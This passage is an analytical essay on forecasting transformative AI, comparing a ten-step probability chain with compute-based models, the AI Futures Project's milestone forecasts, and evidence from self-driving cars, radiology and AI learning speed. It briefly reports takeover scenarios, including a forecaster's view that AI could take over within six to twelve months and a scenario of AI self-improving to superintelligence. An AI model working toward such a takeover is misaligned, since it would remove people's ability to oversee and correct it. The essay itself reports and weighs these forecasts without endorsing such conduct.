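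Other experiments support the critics. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people judge descriptions of events more than the events themselves, so a more detailed description brings more possibilities to mind and raises the estimate. They asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Students who considered "natural causes" as a whole estimated, on average, that they accounted for 58% of deaths. Students who considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. They called this increase the unpacking effect.

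A list of milestones breaks failure down into separate causes. Someone who asks only "could anything stop this by 2043?" may think of two or three obstacles, but if they go through algorithms, learning, cost, robots, chips, regulation, war and disease, they will find something to worry about at every step, and their estimate of the total chance of failure will tend to grow. A list of the ways transformative AGI could succeed would tend to have the opposite effect. The experiment with causes of death can't show which list gives the more accurate estimate, because longer descriptions can also remind people of real possibilities they had neglected.

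With marbles, the experimenter knows the chance of each draw and that the draws are independent, so the product is correct and the intuition is wrong. For transformative AGI, forecasters have to guess both the chances and how the milestones depend on one another. Bar-Hillel's result is a good reason to distrust an intuitive 50%, but it doesn't show that the product of ten guesses is reliable. Studies comparing split forecasts with direct ones haven't settled which are more reliable. MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a quantity could shrink the error enormously or multiply it.

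### Tasks and occupations

AI researchers also give very different answers when a question draws their attention to different parts of the same outcome. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

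The second date should not be later than the first, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. Yet it is 69 years later. In the first round of the survey, which had 352 respondents, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put the 50% point for full automation of labour 122 years away, also much later than the date for all tasks.

One possible explanation resembles unpacking. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. That may have made them think about specific jobs, whereas people can answer a question about "every task" without picturing any particular one. But the two questions also differed in wording, so we can't tell from the survey whether the wording or the preceding questions changed the date.

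This survey undermines the idea that experts have a stable intuitive forecast against which to check a chain estimate, though it doesn't test chain estimates themselves, because no respondent multiplied probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could argue that the later date comes from people who had considered the hard cases, while their critics could argue that a few vivid obstacles were enough to add seven decades. The later date was also unstable, since the forecast for all occupations had been 2164 only a year before. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers to both questions. This is sensible when there is no good reason to prefer either, but it cannot remove a bias that the two groups share.

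### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did so somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances those executives expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

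Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most but still often too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. Most forecasters expected AI to do tasks that take people three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, and it could do so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a later round of Grace and colleagues' survey, in December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that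 by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

That record is a reason to raise low probabilities for the software steps. It is much weaker evidence that multiplying probabilities makes forecasts too low, because Todd did not compare forecasters who used chains with forecasters who did not. Most of the predictions he scored are of single quantities, such as a test result or a company's revenue. People who never multiplied anything also underestimated the speed of progress, so the cause of their error is not specific to chains.

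It does show how a chain could magnify such a mistake, because the errors mostly went in one direction and multiplication compounds errors of that kind. If a forecaster gives each of ten steps a probability of 50% and the right figure is 60%, the right product is about six times the forecaster's. Todd's explanation of his misses suggests how this could happen. In early 2025 he could not tell whether AI would keep to a faster trend that had begun in 2024 or fall back to the older one, so he often chose a number halfway between them. That is reasonable for one question. A forecaster who does it at ten successive steps is behaving as if the trend might change back each time, even though the first few successes would already have shown which trend AI was following.

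Todd's results also cover only part of the 0.4% forecast. He notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Transformative AGI requires such effects, along with cheap robots and far more chips. Someone could accept all of Todd's findings, raise the probabilities of the first two steps to near certainty, and still get a forecast below 2% because of the paper's other eight steps.

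Not all forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for a software engineering test (88% against an actual 80.9%), too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%), and far too low for revenue at three leading companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark scores about as well as those who expected them later, so the scores did not show which group was right about the longer path that a chain of milestones is meant to describe.

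## The case for modelling quantities and dates

Paul Christiano objected to the structure of the ten-step forecast in a long online exchange with Sanders. He argued that algorithms, computing power and robots can partly replace one another, so it makes little sense to set a separate threshold for each. Better algorithms need less computing power for the same work, which makes up for expensive chips. A very capable AI might manage with today's robot bodies, while a weaker one would need better bodies than anyone can build. Christiano wanted forecasters to estimate the quantities themselves, then the probability that the combination is good enough.

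### Five variables and one total

His example uses five random numbers drawn independently from normal distributions. A normal distribution is a symmetric bell curve, so each number has an even chance of landing above its mean. Their sum also has an even chance of landing above its own mean. But the chance that all five numbers land above their means is only ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 3%. A forecaster who estimates the chance of an above-average sum by multiplying the five probabilities gets an answer 16 times too low.

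Multiplying the probabilities leaves out the cases in which a surplus in one variable makes up for a shortfall in another. Out of every 16 draws with a sum above its mean, 15 include at least one number below its own mean. The relative gap is wider for harder targets. If the five variables are equally spread out and each has a 30% chance of reaching its share of the target, all five succeed about 0.24% of the time, but the sum reaches the target about 12% of the time.

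Reductions in the cost of running an AI add up when forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, so a large gain in software can make up for a small one in hardware. Suppose an AI costs 10,000 times too much to run, which is four orders of magnitude. A forecaster might split that into two milestones, a hundredfold improvement in software and a hundredfold improvement in hardware. If software then improves a thousandfold and hardware only tenfold, the AI is affordable (3 + 1 = 4), but the forecaster would count this as a failure because hardware missed its milestone.

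Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. Christiano thought this missed the point. His five numbers are independent, so the conditional probabilities are also 50%, and 1 in 32 is the correct chance that all five beat their means, but not the chance of a high sum. Conditional probabilities correct for milestones that tend to happen together, but they don't solve the problem if the outcome doesn't require every milestone.

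The objection applies to only part of the paper's chain. The hourly cost step already combines gains in software and hardware, and Christiano added a note saying he had been unfair about that. Sanders also pointed out that the step for chips and power averages over a wide range of computing needs. Christiano still could not tell what the 60% for algorithms and the 40% for fast learning measured if the cost step already covered the algorithms' efficiency. The two also disagreed about what existing robot bodies could do. Sanders doubts that they could do most human jobs even under the control of a human-level AI. If he is right, better software cannot make up for poor robots, and a separate milestone for robots is reasonable.

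### Comparing the computing needed with the computing available

Three years before the paper, Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her model uses four inputs to compare the computing needed to train such an AI with the computing a developer could afford.

The first is the number of operations that training would take with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of that year, had taken about 10²³. Nobody knew the figure for a transformative system, so Cotra made several guesses, which she called anchors, by analogy with biology. Some start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI must learn to plan, from seconds to years. Another adds up the activity of every animal brain in evolutionary history. She weighted the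 anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, which covers many orders of magnitude.

The other three inputs change from year to year. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations needed for the same result. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and spending is how much money a developer will put into one training run. Multiplying the three gives effective compute, the computing available adjusted for how efficiently the algorithms use it.

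Cotra's probability for a given year is the share of the distribution at or below that year's effective compute. If developers can afford 10³⁰ effective operations by some year, and a quarter of the distribution lies at or below that number, the model gives a 25% chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year. Repeating this for every year produces a distribution over dates, whose median was in the early 2050s.

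This structure answers Christiano's objection because no input has to reach a threshold of its own. If chips are ten times as expensive as expected, ten times as much spending or algorithms ten times as efficient will make up for it.

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up its own development. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much effective compute must grow to go from automating the first 20% of them to automating them all. As effective compute grows in his model, AI automates more of the tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow even faster. The extension moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

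### How the inputs have fared

Scott Alexander checked these inputs in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a report card on Davidson's model by John Crox and measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They had left out the growing length of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

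| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures.) Growing effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase Alexander has in mind, would take almost 22 years at the forecast rate but less than 12 at the measured rate. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model's predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

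Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

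The anchors had little effect on the forecast dates, though they had attracted much of the ridicule. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and Alexander reports that the model gives almost the same dates with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days. The blogger Nostalgebraist, a critic, had suspected that such a complicated model might really depend on one or two numbers. He mainly meant the steady fall in the price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

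So modelling quantities is also prone to compounding errors, like those that can make long chains come out too low. In a growth model, modest mistakes multiply from year to year instead of from step to step. The gap between 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold looks manageable in a single year, but after ten years it grows to a factor of more than 4,000. Cotra's distribution was also too narrow, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had traced this overconfidence to her use of single values rather than ranges for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency.

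Her approach has the advantage that other people could find the mistake. Researchers can measure growth in algorithmic efficiency every year, so Crox was able to replace one bad number and keep the rest of the model. A reader who doubts the paper's 40% for fast learning has no such measurement to check it against. The corrected model's forecast is still unconfirmed, though. Alexander judges the 2050s too late because most forecasters now expect AGI sooner, but those forecasters could also be wrong.

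### A date for each milestone

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, combines the two approaches. It uses named milestones, as a chain does, but it forecasts when each will arrive instead of whether it will arrive by a fixed year. Three of them matter most here:

- **Automated Coder** is an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
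- **Superhuman AI Researcher** is the point at which such a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

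One of the models behind the scenario extrapolates a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates AI's time horizon, which is how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take skilled people an hour. The forecasters guess what time horizon an AI would need to replace human coders and calculate when the trend will reach it. They repeat this calculation many times, drawing a new value for each uncertain number, such as how long the time horizon takes to double. The probability that the milestone arrives before 2030 is the share of runs in which it does.

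A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of this model in 2025. The model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value and whatever task length counts as good enough. One reader reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for superhuman coding was still 2035.

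The group argues for a curve of this general shape on the grounds that if an AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon has no upper limit, so the trend must at some point rise to infinity. But this doesn't establish whether that happens in four years or forty, and the 10% determined the date. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model. He also argued, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to go to law school. That is a good reason to make some forecast, but it doesn't show that this curve is better than a rough guess.

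In December 2025 the group released a rebuilt version, the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model had put superhuman coding in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. He attributed about two of the five years of delay to AI speeding up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model had not accounted for software improvements becoming harder to find, and it contained a bug. New estimates of the inputs, slower growth in computing and staff, and accounting for the computing that experiments need each added about a year. Most of the change therefore came from corrections to the model, and only a little from new evidence about AI.

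Simulations also let forecasters find conditional probabilities by counting runs, whereas chain forecasters have to imagine that the condition has been met and estimate the probability themselves. In 17% of Lifland's runs, AI's self-improvement accelerates at least as sharply as assumed in the *AI 2027* model. The figure is 35% among the runs in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027. The accuracy of these figures depends on the connections that the modellers built in, including some correlations between inputs that they chose themselves.

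### The revisions of 2026

The rebuilt model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the rebuilt model. He found that one of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, could move the forecast date for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

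Kwa built an alternative model with eight parameters and no time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and Kwa assumes AI does them so quickly that people only have to work on the rest. If AI can do half of the tasks, the same staff get through the work twice as fast, and if it can do 99%, a hundred times as fast. The faster research improves the software, which lets AI take over more tasks. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, even though Kwa assumed AI never automates everything. Most of the uncertainty comes from how quickly software improvements become harder to find, and from how much more capable AI must become to take over more of the work.

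Kwa's much simpler model gives a date in the early 2030s, which is mildly reassuring. But he describes his inputs as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and from asking around, so the models are not independent evidence.

The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier in several steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for Automated Coder changed as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
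|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 update | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 update | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for the April change. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. The first change follows from measurements, but the second is a personal judgement about where to put the threshold, much like the judgements in a chain.

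By August the group had a method that relied less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at that time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

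That calculation is easy to check, but its result changes easily with the inputs. Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift was 1.04, from a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic staff had given an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 puts Automated Coder in the spring of 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in the autumn of 2027. The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and found that all three methods gave similar dates. Its members still disagreed about how late the milestone might come. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

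Forecasts like these let readers check progress long before the final date, whereas a chain with only a probability for 2043 gives them nothing to check in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with what had happened and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

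The largest revision followed a METR report in November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had given a speed-up that large by then less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest progress. When they kept only the runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, every author now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

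Discarding the runs that don't fit is sound if the model is right and the world is one of its faster cases, but if the model is wrong, the few remaining runs contain the same mistake. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but several use figures from Anthropic or its staff, so those would all be off if Anthropic is unusual or its employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

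Christiano has become more worried too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to a different part of the structure. Tadepalli points out that the METR report is about AI that automates AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from there to superiority in virtually every other field as more of the same research. People who expect AGI much later usually dispute this step, because they think AI will need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. Even a perfect measurement of research at Anthropic would not settle that disagreement. The modellers had themselves described their conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

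A chain would list this step separately, for example as "AI that can do AI research also masters other work by the end of 2027", and the forecaster would have to give it a probability. The simulation includes it in a formula, where most readers will never notice it.

### A panel with much later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The milestone was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

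Those dates are about two decades later than the AI Futures Project's, and differences between the milestones explain only some of the gap. The panel's standard is lower in one respect, because it requires matching a 90th-percentile professional rather than a top expert. But it covers every non-physical occupation, so one that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years, whereas the AI Futures Project's "virtually all" tasks allows exceptions. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century, which makes them look earlier than they are. If someone thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, a median of 2050 on that assumption means only a 40% chance by 2050.

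The panel also answered six months before the METR report, and Todd found that superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than other groups. These are good reasons to expect the panel's dates to move earlier. They are weaker reasons to expect a move as far as 2027, because few of the results that Todd scored show whether AI can outperform accountants, lawyers and teachers at their whole jobs. Someone who accepts that AI will soon automate AI research but doubts the step that Tadepalli questions could reasonably stay closer to the panel's dates.

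### What a forecast of dates can hide

None of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires robots or labour at $25 an hour, so even a correct date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI would not be a date for transformative AGI. The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. METR's model has a similar condition, since Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

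These conditions are easy to leave out when quoting the date. If the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is 50% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it is 20%, the overall chance is 40%. The November update comes from people who are calling for a pause. If they succeeded and the milestone did not arrive in 2027, that would not show their model was wrong.

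Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list regulation and war as separate steps, so readers can't overlook them. The original *AI 2027* forecast accounted for geopolitics and the economy only through one overall subjective adjustment, and titotal found no explanation of how it was derived.

The paper's 70% estimate for war is easy to see and challenge, but there is little evidence that it is accurate. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that extending a trend line works for AI's abilities but often gives the wrong answer, or none, for politics. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not.

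Christiano thought that a war is a reason to expect transformative AI later, so it belongs in the estimate of the date and is not a separate hurdle. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had given derailments a fairly high probability partly because they expected transformative AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, to come near the end of the period. A war that caused a five-year delay would push an arrival in 2040 past the deadline, but not an arrival in 2035. The chain has to cover both cases with a single probability. A simulation could draw an arrival date in each run, add the years lost to a war or a new law, and subtract any that a race between governments might save.

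## Whether AI can learn human work quickly enough

The first two of the ten steps, algorithms (60%) and fast learning (40%), reduce the forecast to 24% before accounting for costs, robots or wars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose these figures in 2023, when AI had made little difference to the jobs of drivers or radiologists, their two best-known examples.

### Four tasks that AI had not mastered in 2023

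Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI's progress over the previous decade was astounding. To judge what was still missing, they looked at four tasks that should be much easier than doing every human job.

An ant has only about 250,000 neurons, yet it can walk almost as soon as it becomes an adult. After thirty years of work on walking robots, Boston Dynamics had machines that could do parkour, but its engineers wrote explicit control rules instead of training a neural network. A football-playing robot from DeepMind learned with a neural network, mostly in simulation, but it often tripped on flat ground.

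The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped their connections. The leaders of OpenWorm, a project to simulate the animal, expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. After a decade of work, the simulated worm could not crawl or eat.

The paper lists 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when cars would drive themselves. It counts 27 as already proved too optimistic and the other four as too early to judge. When the paper was written, companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars in ten years, and several, including Uber and Lyft, had given up.

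The last task was radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five or perhaps ten years. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 radiology algorithms, but employers were advertising for more radiologists than before. Kevin Fischer, who had developed an early approved product, pointed out that a radiologist can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and spends much of the working day explaining findings to other doctors.

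Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that "something fundamental is missing" from the algorithms, though they couldn't tell what it was or whether it was one thing. They still thought 60% was reasonable, because researchers had invented two important kinds of neural network in the previous decade and had twenty years left to invent more.

Christiano doubted that these failures revealed much about algorithms. Developers had attempted most such tasks with far less computing than a brain uses, so they might have lacked computing power rather than ideas. Another reader estimated that a developer with 10⁵⁰ operations, a physically impossible amount, would have a 50% chance of reaching AGI with 2013 methods and an 80% chance with 2023 methods. The paper's step excludes this scenario because it requires a realistic amount of computing. But the 60% then depends partly on how powerful computers will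 be by 2043, which the cost step also has to estimate.

The worm is also weak evidence, because OpenWorm is trying to reproduce an animal's nervous system, which an AI developer never has to do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't expect AGI to come from brain simulation either, and they included the worm to illustrate how hard it is to match even a tiny brain.

### Driverless taxis since 2023

According to the paper, Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had worked for 14 years without matching human drivers. But it had overtaken them on safety by the end of 2024 at the latest. The evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in four cities between 2021 and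 2024.

Raw crash reports would have made Waymo's cars look less safe than they were, because until 2025 companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

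The results depend somewhat on which crashes the researchers chose to count. But Waymo's own analysis, which covers 270 million miles up to June 2026, found 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and IIHS found 81% fewer. The two analyses are not fully independent, because IIHS had to rely on mileage figures that Waymo supplies voluntarily.

Waymo's service is still small. It has 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In September 2026 it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But in the places and years that the IIHS study covers, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every mile that a Waymo car drove by itself. The cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and no company has a car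 that can drive itself in all conditions.

So driving no longer belongs on a list of tasks AI has failed to master, but this doesn't show that the missing general algorithm has arrived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were looking for methods that could learn many jobs without decades of engineering for each, and Waymo took 11 years to get from its first research to its first public driverless service. The two also wrote that commercial success for self-driving cars this decade would not surprise them.

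Language models are better evidence for the first step, because a single model can do many kinds of work, and Todd's results show that these models have improved faster than most forecasters expected. Someone who finds this convincing could reasonably raise the probability of the first step from 60% to 90%, which would raise the probability of the whole chain from 0.4% to 0.6%.

### Radiologists since 2023

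Hinton's ten years ended in 2026, and radiologists are still in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number working in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026, 1,470 of the 7,469 job postings for radiologists had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only about image analysis.

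These figures are a poor guide to how well AI reads scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so hospitals would need radiologists even if AI never made a mistake. An ageing population also needs more scans. And when AI saves radiologists time on reading, they can spend it advising other doctors, monitoring patients and sometimes carrying out procedures. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suggests that AI may instead be taking the routine work that beginners used to learn from, but gives no figures for this.

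The products on sale automate part of a radiologist's work. *Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes a system that drafts a mammogram report only when the scan looks negative or benign, and a physician must review and sign every draft. Vara, a breast-screening company, received European certification in September 2026 to issue reports on normal scans in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Neither product replaces radiologists on abnormal scans.

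Radiology therefore supports the paper's point that mastering one task is far from doing a whole job. It is much weaker support for the 60% probability given to the algorithms step, because radiologists still have jobs partly for legal reasons. The paper has a separate step for regulation, so a forecaster who also lowers the algorithms probability because radiologists are still employed may be counting the same obstacle twice.

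### A hundred soufflés

The second step concerns how long AI would take to learn, assuming the right algorithms exist. Learning can be slow when it is sequential, meaning that each attempt depends on the result of the one before. The paper gives the example of a chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time and improves the technique after each. If a soufflé takes an hour, the series takes 100 hours. A faster computer would help an AI chef analyse each result, but the next soufflé would still take an hour. A hundred ovens would let the chef bake all the soufflés at once, but with the same flawed technique.

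Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that people learn almost everything important this way, and that complex skilled work takes 20 to 30 years from birth to learn. AI's one advantage would be that its developers could copy it. Once one AI had the equivalent of a school education, copies of it could study every university subject at the same time. But copying would not shorten the path from infancy to a single profession. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expected computers powerful enough for human-scale AI to arrive only shortly before 2043, in which case AI chemists and lawyers might not be ready until 2073.

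They describe three ways to shorten the process:

- **Simulation.** AI practises in a computer model of the task, as DeepMind's robot did. Developers would need accurate models of a huge variety of jobs.
- **Recorded data.** Developers collect recordings of people at work, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train AI on them until it can pick up advanced tasks quickly.
- **Parallel practice.** Many copies practise at once and pool what they learn. They get through more attempts, but make many of them before anyone has corrected the technique.

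They gave a 40% chance that one of these methods, a combination of them, or a method nobody has thought of would work across the economy in time, and thought even that might be too high. In games, AI that practised against itself had beaten AI that learned only from records of play, and they expected the same in other work. They also wondered whether anyone would bother with difficult shortcuts if people could teach AI patiently, as they teach each other.

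Recorded data has been a very good shortcut for teaching AI desk work. Developers first train language models on enormous amounts of text, and the models have learned to write software without years of office experience. No comparable store of recordings exists for plumbing or nursing, so this success is weaker evidence about how quickly AI can learn physical jobs.

### What "learning speed" means

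An AI can learn in a short time and still need far more examples than a person. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games, played 44 million games in nine hours. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players within a day, but a person who learned so little from each game would never become a good player.

The milestone has a deadline, so AI must learn quickly in calendar time. It can do so without sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, where examples are fast to gather, cheap and harmless. A simulated board game meets all three conditions, but a mile of real driving is slow and expensive, and a collision can kill someone. Sanders found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on huge numbers of children. Christiano agreed that AI is much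 worse than people at learning quickly, but expected it to transform the world well before it caught up.

"Learning speed" can also mean how well an AI learns on the job, for example, how a particular office files its records. The milestone requires this too, because an AI that knew a trade in general but could not adapt to an employer would leave much of the work to people. This learning would normally take days or months, so it is much less likely to cause a missed deadline than the decades of basic education.

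### Ten thousand copies

Christiano thought parallel practice could solve most of the problem. A developer can run ten thousand copies of an AI, which would only have to learn ten times as fast as a single copy to cut 20 or 30 years of learning to two or three. That leaves room for a great deal of waste, because each tenfold increase in the number of copies would have to shorten the process by only about 44%.

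He also estimated the time from existing methods of reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries something, receives a score and adjusts. Extrapolating from these, he expected a task to need about 10,000 rounds in sequence, with a very large number of copies practising in each round. If a round takes an hour, that comes to a little over a year. The result depends heavily on how long the AI must wait for useful feedback:

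| Wait for feedback | 10,000 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 days | under 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 14 months | 4 days |
| 1 day | 27 years | 3 months |
| 1 month | 830 years | 8 years |

Christiano found it hard to think of a physical task that gives no useful feedback within an hour. That seems right for carpentry and baking, but it is less convincing for farming or treating chronic illness, where months may pass before anyone knows whether a decision was good. AI could not learn such work through 10,000 rounds of trial and feedback, but people don't learn it that way either. A farmer sees perhaps forty harvests in a career and manages by applying knowledge from elsewhere.

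Christiano also argued that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine in tens of hours because they already know how objects move and how other machines behave, and that an AI could draw on simulations, predictions of what experts would do, and practice at shorter tasks. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each on a different farm, would also see more soils and weather in one season than any farmer sees in a lifetime, although they would still have to wait until harvest to see the results.

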